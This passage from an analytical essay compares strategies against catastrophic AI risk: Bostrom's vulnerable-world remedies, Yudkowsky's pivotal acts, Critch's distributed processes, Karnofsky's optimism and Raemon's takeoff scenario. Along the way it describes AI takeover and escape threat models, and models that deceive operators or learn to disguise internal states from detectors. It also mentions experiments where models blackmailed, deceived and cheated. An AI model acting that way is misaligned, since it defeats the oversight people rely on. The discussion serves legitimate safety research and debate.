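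The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
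- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than the one for existential catastrophe.

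Superintelligence appears only briefly in the paper. In a note, Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take bigger risks. He groups this with cases in which technology gives a few powerful actors a reason to do something ruinous, as when two nuclear powers each gain by striking first.

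AI might not remain a technology that only a few actors can build. Yudkowsky expects ever weaker organisations to become able to build dangerous systems as chips and methods improve. The problem would then look more like the home-made bomb, with too many possible builders for a few governments to bargain with. Bostrom also discusses technologies with a hidden flaw, which even perfectly coordinated people would pursue because they wrongly thought the benefits outweighed the risks. If alignment fails in this way, putting a single careful authority in charge of AI would not prevent the disaster unless the authority also knew that it should not build the system.

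There are four ways, in theory, to make a vulnerable world stable:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer has such a wide range of them.
3. Create extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Create effective global governance.

Bostrom rejects stopping all invention because it would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe itself. But he thinks it can make sense to give up particular dangerous lines of research, such as easier ways to enrich uranium, and to develop protective technologies first where possible. Changing motives could help when only a few states have the dangerous technology, but it does little when a single person can cause the disaster. He suggests that halving the number of people who would use such a technology destructively might lower the risk from them by only 5% or 10%.

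That leaves policing and governance. To show what the strongest policing might look like, he imagines that everyone has to wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with states that refused to police their own people or wanted the dangerous technology for themselves.

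Bostrom argues only that the hypothesis provides one considerable reason for stronger policing and global governance, not that the world should build this system. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. Other reasons might outweigh this one, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. He does mention that any future tyrant could switch on a surveillance system kept on standby for emergencies. He suggests starting with smaller measures in the fields that look most dangerous.

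A worldwide halt to superintelligence would be a limited case of the first remedy, but it would need some of the third and fourth to work. How much depends on how hard dangerous AI is to build. If building it requires enormous data centres, governments could inspect them and leave most people alone. If it eventually takes only a few ordinary computers, enforcement would have to be much more like the tags.

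### The pivotal act and its dilemma

In 2022 Yudkowsky had in mind a different kind of intervention, which one AI project could carry out without waiting for governments. He called it a "pivotal act", a term from a 2015 article on the website Arbital. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes his original definition, an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

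He wanted people to use the term strictly, because almost any research can seem important if its advocates trace enough indirect benefits. An AI that could tell mathematicians which statements are provable would help mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research, but so do many other things. He did not think such an AI would change humanity's chances much. As an example of an AI that would, he gave one that could upload human researchers, meaning copy their minds into computers. The uploads could do decades or even centuries of alignment work that nobody would otherwise have time to do.

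Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list that the intervention has to stop everyone else from building an unaligned superintelligence. His usual example is an AI that makes microscopic machines to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train large AI systems. He said he did not advocate this. He chose it because it was slightly harder than whatever would be necessary, and because he thought every workable act he knew of was too extreme for polite discussion.

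The example leads to a dilemma about how capable the project's AI should be. An AI too weak to be dangerous might be useful, perhaps by posting well-argued comments online to improve public debate, but it would leave rivals free to carry on. An AI that can find and destroy every advanced chip, including those whose owners want to protect them, could invent powerful technology and outwit people trying to stop it, so it could also kill everyone. The project would have to align this AI before giving it the job, and couldn't practise the job repeatedly because people would notice the first attempt.

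Yudkowsky concluded that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. If such an act existed, he argued, people could probably do it already without AI. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable and don't want to be stopped.

This last step is convincing for a project that has to act against everyone else's wishes, but weaker for one that has allies. One reader of Critch's first post on the subject suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. A person with unlimited technical ability would not need anyone's permission, and a ruler with enough political power would not need advanced AI. In between, a project with government support might get by with a less capable AI, which would be easier to test and align. Yudkowsky's claim that people can't do the job without AI also depends on what governments are willing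 to do, which can change.

Bensinger suggested a less destructive act. An aligned AI could help build fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who would then watch AI projects around the world and step in only where one became dangerous. This would spare most people's computers. The plan still requires an AI that can do the science needed to copy a brain, and it is unclear why everyone else should trust the copies.

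### Critch's objection to planning one

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch says he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed the first company with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. By force he means hacking, physical sabotage, threats, and AI-generated media campaigns to get competitors closed down legally. He thinks this plan would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. He agrees with these people that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects will probably build an unsafe system if the world allows them to continue. But he rejects the conclusion that the leading company should attack the rest.

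His first reason is what the plan would do to the company. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, or at least to tolerate doing so. Other organisations would not want to work with them. As the company grew, its staff would begin to suspect each other, because new hires would have different opinions and might not support the plan. If the company did get a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, which would make it hard to stop them from acting rashly.

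The plan would also give competitors a strong reason to get a powerful AI first, and they would take more risks to do it. Staff change jobs, so competitors would learn that someone intended to break into their property, and they might fear for their physical safety if the attack went wrong. Critch adds that invading other people's property is dangerous enough without using an AGI, which might be deceiving its makers about its goals.

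Critch thinks the argument for a pivotal act leaves out the years before AGI, when a company will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those people can then help regulate AI, so the company doesn't have to solve the whole problem by itself at the last minute. Critch agrees that humanity should have ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan and build them.

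Critch's argument is mostly a prediction about how organisations would behave. He had no example of an AI company that had adopted the plan and suffered for it, and he was relieved that the leading ones seemed to reject it. But his prediction about fear is easy to believe. Even supporters of Yudkowsky's argument worried about how outsiders would hear it. A reader of *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* advised leaving out the whole section on pivotal acts because it was "wildly inappropriate" for technology executives or military leaders. The writer kept the section but removed the example of burning GPUs.

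Another reader objected that a company's earlier intentions would hardly matter. Once the company had an aligned AGI, it could ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would persuade it to drop a bad plan or adopt a good one. That may be true at that point, but competitors would already have been reacting to the company's apparent intentions for years. They would have no reason to assume that the company's AGI would be aligned, or that it would care about them.

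### Spreading the change over many institutions

Two months later, Critch published a second post about what to do instead. He still thought humanity needed to change course, and he accepted Yudkowsky's point that no weak AI could bring this about alone. But he distinguished a pivotal outcome, a large change that makes humanity safer, from a pivotal process, which reaches that outcome through many acts by many people and institutions.

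Critch's example is an immune system against rogue AI. The entire internet would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everyone, it would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some companies and states might design the devices, others might build them, and each country might install its own. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would have to fear that one group was about to take over. He doesn't promise that people would manage to coordinate.

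Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Someone would have to control the devices, monitor every computer in the world, and decide what to do about countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be honest about how frightening such plans are.

He has a point about this example. A network that can shut down any computer in any country is close to Bostrom's combination of policing and global governance, even if many institutions helped build it. But Critch's approach doesn't depend on the example. Better computer security and rules for the largest AI projects wouldn't give anyone the power to shut down computers worldwide. Even together, though, such measures may not be enough to change humanity's course.

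A critic in the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* compared AI with a nuclear power plant. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but engineers don't rely on that. They make plants safe through many layers of protection, so that one fault doesn't lead to the next. He suggested looking for all the forces that might push AI development in a safer direction, including profit. If aligned systems also turn out to work better, for instance, developers will have a commercial reason to improve alignment.

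The original poster was less sure. He replied that many vague plans sound somewhat helpful but would not end the period of danger even if people carried out all of them. Nuclear plants can also be a misleading comparison, because a reactor doesn't look for gaps between its safety systems. And a country can run its own plants safely without making every other country do the same, but with superintelligence it is not enough for one country to be safe.

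### Whether coordination would come in time

The main reply to Critch is that there would be too little time. Bensinger expects that once some group works out how to build AGI, an AI will destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process comes first. He also expects careful groups to be slower than careless ones. Every committee or extra step would slow the careful groups further, and might make them cut corners. He argues that people confuse two meanings of "safer". When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they made it less likely that a test would harm anyone, but the lack of tests caused far more harm. Similarly, a project that refuses to do anything drastic is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but that doesn't mean a disaster is less likely overall.

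Bostrom gives broader reasons for the same concern. Governments need time to understand a danger, negotiate, and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. But people may need protection soon after a danger becomes clear, or even before. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament.

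Incomplete coordination may also help. Suppose that five groups can build a dangerous AI, and that each has an independent 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years is about 7%. If an agreement stops four of the groups, the chance rises to 59%. The agreement doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining group is still a danger every year, but it makes humanity much more likely to survive long enough to improve the agreement.

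So the reply is a strong argument against relying on a slow process alone, but it does little to support a unilateral act. Speed is useful only if the project has an aligned AI powerful enough to do the job, and the pessimists think that nobody is likely to have one in time. If alignment is as hard as they believe, the project can either attack quickly with an AI it can't trust or wait. People can at least start a slow process before the AI exists. Bensinger wanted people to discuss pivotal acts openly and well in advance, in case nothing else worked, and did not want anyone to rush into a plan that would itself destroy the world.

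One reader of Critch's first post attributed the disagreement to different views of politics. In this reader's view, people who expect the United Nations to act if shown enough evidence have little reason to favour a unilateral act. Those who favour one mostly think no evidence would be enough, and they don't consider "humanity should do this" a plan.

### From an aligned AI to a halt by governments

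MIRI's move from a pivotal act to a worldwide halt is less of a reversal than it looks, because a halt needs no advanced AI. Yudkowsky's dilemma meant that a pivotal act needed an AI that was both extremely powerful and aligned, and MIRI didn't expect anyone to have one before someone else built an unaligned AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky said that people couldn't solve the problem without AI because their opponents were about as strong as they were. That is true of one AI company facing others, but governments are much stronger than any company, at least until a company has a superintelligence. But a halt depends on a kind of worldwide cooperation that he had previously thought unachievable.

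A halt on its own only delays the danger. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that people had begun to use “pivotal act” for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. Someone replied that a delay can count if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if another project would make humanity safe within six years.

MIRI's plan is partly meant to give alignment research more time. Yudkowsky thought the time limit and the need to succeed on the first critical attempt would each be a terrible challenge by historical standards, even alone. A long halt would largely remove the time limit. Researchers would still have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but they would have much longer to study weaker systems and understand why those systems behave as they do.

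The other part of the plan, which Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book, is to make people more intelligent. This would address MIRI's complaint that too few people can judge alignment proposals. Much more intelligent researchers might see flaws that everyone now misses. They would also start with human motives, whereas AI developers have to find a way to give a machine the right ones.

Genetic enhancement would be the slowest route. A child born with a genetic advantage in 2030 would probably not be leading a research field until the late 2050s, so the halt would have to last at least until then. Devices connected to the brain could help adults sooner if they worked well enough. Uploading people's minds might help most, because the copies could think faster than anyone alive, but it might require technology that people can't develop quickly without advanced AI.

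More intelligent people would also be better at building AI, so the halt would have to stop them too. Human motives don't guarantee safety, especially in a mind that people have copied, sped up and altered many times. Bostrom lists an uploaded human who becomes superintelligent and takes over the world as one way a singleton might form. Modest enhancement avoids most of this danger but would help less. It may still be worth pursuing during a long halt, but if the halt were short, very few of the people it was meant to produce would be old enough to work on the problem.

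### The three routes compared

| | Unilateral act | Government halt | Distributed process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One AI project, using its own AI | Governments, acting together | Many companies, states and other institutions, each doing a part |
| What people must solve first | How to align an AI that can overpower every rival | How to get enough governments to agree, and how to catch anyone who cheats | How to make many partial measures add up to enough protection |
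| How it could cause a disaster | The AI turns out to be unaligned, the project becomes a tyranny, or fear of the plan speeds up the race | Enforcement leads to war or oppression, or the halt collapses and developers race ahead with better chips | People trust a set of measures that leaves a fatal gap, or together build a control system that someone later seizes |

A unilateral act is useful in the fewest cases. It is likely to cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent if nobody can align a very powerful AI, and there is much less need for it if almost everyone can. It makes most sense if a careful project can align its AI, its rivals can't or won't, and governments will not act in time. Even then, the project would have to be right that its own AI is aligned, and several projects might each believe they were the careful one.

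A halt doesn't require anyone to align a superintelligence first, which is its main advantage if the pessimists are right about alignment. If they are wrong, the world would give up or postpone large benefits and take on the risks of enforcement with less justification. A distributed process requires less at the start, and people can stop or correct the parts that go badly. It could also lead to a halt if several countries restricted their own largest AI projects, learned to check on each other, and later combined their rules into a worldwide ban. That would take longer than an immediate agreement, but it wouldn't require every government to accept the pessimists' whole argument at the start.

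## Arguments that luck could be enough

Someone can accept much of the case for pessimism and still hope that the pessimists have misjudged something important. Yudkowsky himself allows for this in his "death with dignity" post of April 2022. He could foresee no course that led to survival, but he adds that people might live if he is wrong in a helpful way, which he calls a positive model violation, or a miracle. Other writers think such luck is much more likely than he does, and that ordinary efforts could be enough to make use of it.

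### Preparing for luck without counting on it

Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, the scale on which the logistic success curve becomes a straight line. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, however small the chance was. This gives people who expect to fail a reason to prefer a good effort to a poor one. For example, he expected research into the inner workings of neural networks to produce at best a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators, which managers would ignore. He still thought it better for humanity to die with that warning than without it.

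The same work would also help people make use of a miracle if one came. An unexpectedly reliable way to detect deception would do little for a company where nobody understood it or where managers never stopped a project. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to prepare for good luck in general, without assuming any particular piece of it.

He doesn't expect the miracle. When engineers misunderstand something basic about rockets, he points out, the rocket usually explodes sooner and hardly ever flies perfectly on half the fuel. He also doubts that a fright would make people more careful or reasonable.

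The rocket comparison works better for plans than for forecasts. Most errors in an engineer's plan are bad news because the engineer is counting on nearly everything going right. Someone who forecasts near-certain death expects nearly everything to go wrong, which leaves more room for errors to help. Yudkowsky says he has already allowed for the usual nasty surprises. If so, he has no reason to lower his estimate again when they happen. Someone with a well-judged estimate of a 1% chance of survival should expect frequent small disappointments and, rarely, a large improvement. If a discovery that would raise that chance to 50% had a probability above 2%, the original estimate would be too low.

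*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* objects that Yudkowsky's post contained no substantial arguments for its view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon, and that it spread mainly because people give his opinions so much weight. The post is mostly advice on how to behave if that view is right. Yudkowsky published his list of reasons for it two months later.

### The cost of convenient assumptions

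People with a clever scheme that will probably fail may reason that everyone will die if it does, so they might as well act as though it will work. Yudkowsky advises against this, partly because people seldom do it only once. Each time they meet another discouraging fact, they assume it is false too.

Suppose a plan depends on governments passing strict rules in time, AI progress slowing down, and a simple alignment method working at the first attempt. The planner gives each a 20% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Someone who takes all three for granted is preparing for a 1-in-125 outcome, and their work may be useless or harmful in any other. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an investor suggests assuming that everything a security expert has told her is false, since she can't win if it is true. The expert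 can just about imagine someone making such an assumption once in a lifetime.

However, one good outcome may make others more likely. Suppose strict rules have a 20% chance of being adopted and would make a slowdown 60% likely, and both together would give researchers enough time to make the alignment method 50% likely to succeed. The chance of all three is then 6%. A reader of *The multiple stage fallacy* makes a similar point about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Somebody had multiplied many separate estimates and got only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. But if the early stages did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful business, and that would also help with the later stages.

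Humanity might also survive in ways that need none of the three assumptions. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* warns that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing steps that must all succeed and leaving out the alternatives. The 0.8% figure is a good reason not to stake everything on one imagined world, but it is not an estimate of humanity's chances of survival.

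*Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope* describes an informal exercise that illustrates the temptation. The organiser asked three young alignment researchers to plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* without trying anything out first. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. All three plans failed. The researchers tried twice more with new assumptions, and one cautiously lowered their estimate to 60%. All nine predictions were wrong. If the estimates had been accurate and independent, nine failures in a row would have happened about once in 40,000 attempts.

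The game is full of deliberate traps, so its players may be wrong more often than researchers are. But its designers made sure that every level has a solution, which nobody can guarantee for alignment. A later group, with more experienced and more pessimistic members, did better. One person solved the level at the first attempt. Another made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance, and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were. With so few people, the exercise is weak evidence of how often researchers fool themselves. It does show how someone can go from thinking "this has to be true or I'm stuck" to thinking "this is probably true" without noticing.

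Yudkowsky recommends discounting this sort of optimism very heavily. He says that in a field as treacherous as alignment, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has practically none, and a plan that looked certain to work even to him might have a 50% chance. He offers no data for these figures. He adds that desperate schemes usually do harm, because the people who invent them answer every criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

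### Playing to your outs

In reply, Ladish accepts the long odds but rejects the language of dying. Ladish draws an analogy to the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and tries only to limit the damage will usually lose anyway, so Ladish argues that it is better to work out which cards could turn the game around and play as though one of them may come.

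*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* says its strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. Ladish finds "dying with dignity" depressing because it makes him think of a patient who has accepted death. A leading alignment researcher told him that repeatedly hearing "all your plans will fail" had hurt their motivation. He worries that too few people are trying to make good plans, while Yudkowsky worries more about people believing in bad ones.

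Ladish thinks most of the work might be looking for outs, such as new alignment methods or ways to slow an arms race, rather than waiting for one particular lucky event. He also thinks it is reasonable to work on one necessary part of a larger plan when the other parts look unlikely, as long as people don't start believing those parts are likely.

Several readers objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, while people facing AI don't know all the ways they might survive. Someone sure they have found the only way out may ruin others they never noticed. One reader compared this to debugging, where programmers who don't know where the bugs are tidy up the whole code. "Dignity" suggests that kind of general improvement, which could help after many different surprises, whereas "outs" suggests choosing a target.

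Maximizing the chance of winning, as a card player does, also differs mathematically from counting bits of dignity, which is easy to miss because both are discussed in terms of log odds. A plan might be equally likely to double or halve the odds of survival. This leaves the average log odds unchanged, so someone counting bits of dignity would have no reason to choose it. But if the chance of survival starts at 1%, the plan leads to about 2% or 0.5%, for an average of 1.24%, so the card player should take the gamble. If the chance started at 50%, the average would stay the same, and at 99% it would fall slightly.

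Playing to one's outs therefore favours gambles when the position is bad, and one reader compared it to the "Hail Mary" pass in American football. Such gambles are sensible for players who really are losing but dangerous for those who wrongly believe they are. Another reader pointed out that an action with serious drawbacks might be worthwhile if it made survival 2% more likely but not if it made survival 0.02% more likely. A player whose only goal is to win has no reason to consider the size of the improvement.

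### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity might have "success without dignity". He gave humanity a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields and communities concerned with misaligned AI hardly grew beyond their size at the time and produced no very surprising insights. He still saw value in extra effort, because he thought the situation could go many different ways and that effort makes the most difference in such situations.

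Karnofsky begins with AI of roughly human ability, which he says might be fiendishly hard to align, but might also be easy, or hardly a problem at all. In 2023 the most capable models had learned mainly by predicting human writing, followed by a little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good results. Karnofsky found this fairly reassuring. A model trained on so much human writing probably already has a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for", and a small amount of reward might be enough to make it act on that concept. It would also have the concept of fooling the supervisor, but a human-level AI might struggle to do so if developers ran even basic checks.

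He expected the picture to get worse as developers trained models on long tasks and judged only the results, because an AI can then earn rewards through steps that nobody has looked at. Developers have since moved in that direction. But Karnofsky could also name several countermeasures that might work well without a scientific breakthrough:

- Developers could train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other systems are dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments in depth.
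- They could search hard for situations in which a model behaves badly, and train the bad behaviour away.
- They could train a model on its own internal states, for instance by penalising signs of dishonesty.

Companies might do some of this just to avoid lawsuits. Training on internal states could teach a model to disguise them, a problem Yudkowsky raises about detectors of dangerous thoughts. Karnofsky thinks an AI of about human ability may be unable to disguise its internal states, so the method could work long enough to get started.

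If alignment at this level takes little extra effort, most developers will do it, and aligned systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Karnofsky thinks this advantage could then grow, as people and their AI systems use it to hold the misaligned ones back. Greater numbers help less if a single failure is irreversible. One reader worried that a misaligned AI might launch a probe that copies itself across space, beyond anyone's reach. Another replied that a missile could catch the probe, since the probe has to slow down before it lands and the missile doesn't. The AI would first have to build and launch the probe without anyone noticing.

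Once people know how to make human-level AI safe, they face what Karnofsky calls the deployment problem. Somebody may still build a stronger system that the old methods don't work on, or build an ordinary one carelessly or maliciously. He describes three ways this could end well. AI researchers might discover an alignment method that takes few resources and keeps working as systems improve, so that nearly everyone uses it. They might produce a decisive demonstration of the danger and help persuade governments to set standards and monitor developers. Or AI might become so good at finding and fixing security flaws that defenders have the advantage and can contain even very capable systems. One success of this kind might be enough, so safety research would not have to keep up with AI progress forever.

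Karnofsky considers three arguments against his account:

1. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors so quickly that they never have a period with aligned human-level systems. He expects a fast takeoff by historical standards, perhaps with only months between human-level AI and something much stronger, but thinks those months could contain a great deal of work by AI researchers.
2. It might be very hard to build even a human-level AI that doesn't have ambitious goals of its own. He had discussed this at length with Soares and remained unconvinced.
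3. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones.

Karnofsky finds all three arguments for doom plausible and gives each a probability below 50%, but any one of them could be enough to defeat his account. If each has a 40% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If they tend to be right or wrong together, that chance could be as high as 60%. So Karnofsky can consider each argument probably wrong and still think doom more likely than not. His estimate of "more than 10%" is consistent with these numbers, and so would be a figure several times larger.

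He also draws on a general impression that successful human efforts look dreadful from close up. People wiped out smallpox, made solar power cheap, and have not set off a nuclear weapon since 1945 except in tests. He doubts that any of this would have looked competent to someone watching the details. A bednet with large holes may still prevent malaria. These cases all turned out well, so they can't show how often muddled efforts fail, but they do count against the idea that an effort must meet expert standards to succeed.

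Karnofsky's view changes which work seems worthwhile. People who expect to need a miracle, he says, tend to care only about gaining time and finding brilliant researchers with unexpected ideas. If many small things can affect the outcome, clear communication, good relations with regulators, computer security and a decent public reputation also matter. He suspects some researchers favour the view that a miracle is needed because they dislike these other kinds of work.

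### Whether luck is the right starting assumption

Karnofsky also claims that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default, so that the pessimists have the burden of proof. He reasons that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event and that his assumption of minimal effort doesn't settle much else about the future, so nobody should call a takeover certain without a very good argument.

That is sound, but an estimate of 99% is also short of certainty, so the default doesn't distinguish Karnofsky's view from that of most pessimists. It would favour a substantial chance of survival only if being a specific outcome made takeover improbable, and how specific an outcome looks depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

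If someone knows nothing about AI and treats every outcome on a list as equally likely, the probability they give to takeover depends on how they divide up the outcomes, even though the facts stay the same. If the list contains only "takeover" and "no takeover", each gets 50%. If they split "no takeover" into easy alignment, strong defences and a worldwide ban, takeover drops to 25%. If they instead list all the goals an AI might have, very few include keeping humans alive and in charge, so survival now looks like the specific outcome and takeover gets nearly all the probability.

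*We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) shows how facts about the way companies build AI can decide between such lists. It accepts that if highly intelligent agents came at random from the whole range of possible designs and had to compete for survival, ruthless ones would probably win and humanity would be doomed. But training is expensive and each model builds on earlier ones, so developers will explore only a tiny part of that range, and the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of today's models. This is a reason to give the friendlier designs more weight than a simple count would, but someone without those facts would have no default to fall back on.

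Readers of Karnofsky's argument had the same difficulty when they looked for precedents. One considered how other species have fared since humans became the most intelligent animals. Housecats have done well, and rats and raccoons have done fine without people intending it. Whales and gorillas suffered badly before people began to protect them. Other human species died out, and farmed pigs and chickens may have fared worst. Another reader replied that one can get almost any answer by choosing a different comparison.

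A third reader accepted Karnofsky's default but did not consider it a strong one. People who introduce a powerful technology have rarely foreseen its long-term effects. Social media companies, for example, did little at first about the ways their products might damage society. In this reader's view, talk of "avoiding a catastrophe" wrongly suggests that the future will be fine unless something goes wrong. People have never had much control over technological change, so a good outcome would require them to coordinate much better. This is a fair reply, but neither it nor the default settles much without the detailed arguments about alignment and takeoff.

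### Alignment by default

Some writers go further than Karnofsky and think the first part of his account is already coming true. In *Alignment By Default*, an early post on the idea from several years ago, the researcher John Wentworth considered whether AI might end up aligned if developers just kept adding data and computing power and using whatever seemed to work. He thought a powerful enough system might form its own concept of human values while learning from large amounts of data. He gave this approach about a 10% chance of working, and suspected it was a better bet than many more elaborate proposals.

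*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) is much more confident, though its author admits to not being fully convinced. It argues that "intent alignment", meaning that an AI tries to do what people want, is basically happening. Pessimists expected training to produce the wrong goals, but the author sees systems that are really nice and a little naive, like the world's smartest 12-year-old. These systems have read many stories about AI taking over, but the author has not seen them seriously consider it and asks why they would suddenly start.

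A defender of the same view adds that people can recover from many failures. Engineers learn from a fallen bridge and build the next one better, and developers can learn from a badly behaved chatbot in the same way. This assumes that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The defender expects none to, partly because new models need enormous amounts of money and improve fairly slowly during training. Even so, the defender wants Anthropic's alignment researchers to carry on, and thinks humanity would be in terrible shape if they all stopped. "By default" here assumes that today's substantial alignment effort continues at about the same level.

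The observation about takeover concerned the models of 2025, and how models behave in tests has since become a large subject. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. But it finds that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. A model that goes wrong half as often can still be more dangerous than the last one if people trust it with ten times as much. Developers also haven't solved the problem of users deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

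Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* contrasts the optimism with experiments in which researchers got models to blackmail, deceive and cheat. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks trouble is particularly likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many more things, including hide what it is doing. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that developers won't produce it without regulation.

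Amodei's point is a version of the first-attempt argument, and the good behaviour of weaker models can't fully rebut it. That behaviour does make Karnofsky's first step more believable, because the step only requires that systems of about human ability be safe. To extend the case to superintelligence, an optimist has to explain why the good behaviour would last.

One reader of the debate suggested that today's methods might produce superintelligent systems that care about people slightly, roughly as people care about strangers. These systems would let humanity live, but they would keep control permanently and wouldn't give up much for humanity's sake.

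### A mild takeoff that still removes humans

The LessWrong writer Raemon thinks that even this partial success would probably not last. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes an optimistic scenario in which AI improves gradually and experiments on human-level systems are a decent guide to somewhat stronger ones. The first superintelligent systems are fairly nice. People build defences that catch any AI trying to improve itself explosively, and everyone agrees to leave Earth alone as a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority is in charge. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, about 10 to 80 years later.

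The reason is that digital minds will evolve, since people or machines can easily copy and alter them. Some will be what Raemon calls "grabby", meaning that they try to take as many resources as possible, and their copies will be grabby too. At first this may do little harm, because the solar system has plenty of unused material and defence may be easier than attack. By the time the unused material runs out, the grabbier minds will control more than the others, and humans will hold resources that they can't defend.

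Raemon illustrates the temptation with *Factorio*, a computer game about building an industrial base on an inhabited planet. Raemon tried hard to avoid harming the inhabitants, but the only oil in sight lay in the middle of one of their colonies, and it became very easy to see how much simpler everything would be without them. Human empires have often given in to the same temptation when dealing with weaker peoples. An AI could do better than a well-meaning human, since it might alter itself to stop feeling tempted. But the first generation of AIs' decision to be kind does not bind its successors, which would arrive fast. AI systems might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so a few decades could contain thousands of years of change.

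Much of this reasoning comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the present is an unusual "dream time". For most of history, population grew until people had barely enough to live on. In the last few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, so people can afford to be generous. Once minds can copy themselves in moments, population could catch up again. Hanson is much less troubled by this than Raemon is. He replies that preventing it would take an authority with almost absurd power, and that such an authority might also prevent most worthwhile change.

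Raemon's post invites counterarguments. One is that superintelligent systems might see the problem coming and agree to stop it. Raemon accepts that this would work, provided that systems which still care about such things act while they are strong enough to win. A reader pointed out that if defence of a region can be made unbeatable, humans might lose the rest of the universe but keep Earth. Another said that optimists actually expect AI systems to turn out properly aligned, even though nobody can prove it in advance. Raemon's argument applies instead to people who expect a messy, competitive world to work itself out while its AI systems are only somewhat nice. Raemon claims moderate confidence at most, and considers the starting assumptions far too optimistic anyway.

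### Luck needed once and luck needed repeatedly

Karnofsky and Raemon are partly talking about different amounts of luck. In Karnofsky's account, people need to be lucky during a fairly short period. If they are, aligned systems help make the world safer, and later generations need less luck. In Raemon's account, every generation of AI has to turn out well. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its good values intact, those values would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations.

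The same arithmetic applies to any danger that persists. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%. Over ten thousand years, the chance falls to about one in 22,000.

Now suppose that the yearly risk starts at 0.1% but halves every century:

| Period | Chance of catastrophe if the yearly risk stays at 0.1% | Chance of catastrophe if it halves each century |
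|---|---|---|
| First 100 years | 10% | 10% |
| First 200 years | 18% | 14% |
| First 500 years | 39% | 18% |
| First 1,000 years | 63% | 18% |

If the risk halves each century, the total chance of catastrophe almost stops rising after five hundred years and never goes much above 18%, even if humanity lasts forever. But the risk has to fall fast enough. If it fell to a half of its original level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on, a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain, though it could take a very long time.

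Whether humanity survives over a long future after one lucky escape therefore depends on whether people use the escape to reduce the remaining danger. Each of Karnofsky's three good endings would reduce it, at least for a while. A cheap alignment method that worked at any level of ability would reduce it most, while a monitoring system would protect people only as long as governments kept it running. Raemon doubts that anything short of a very powerful and wise permanent safeguard would bring the risk down far enough.

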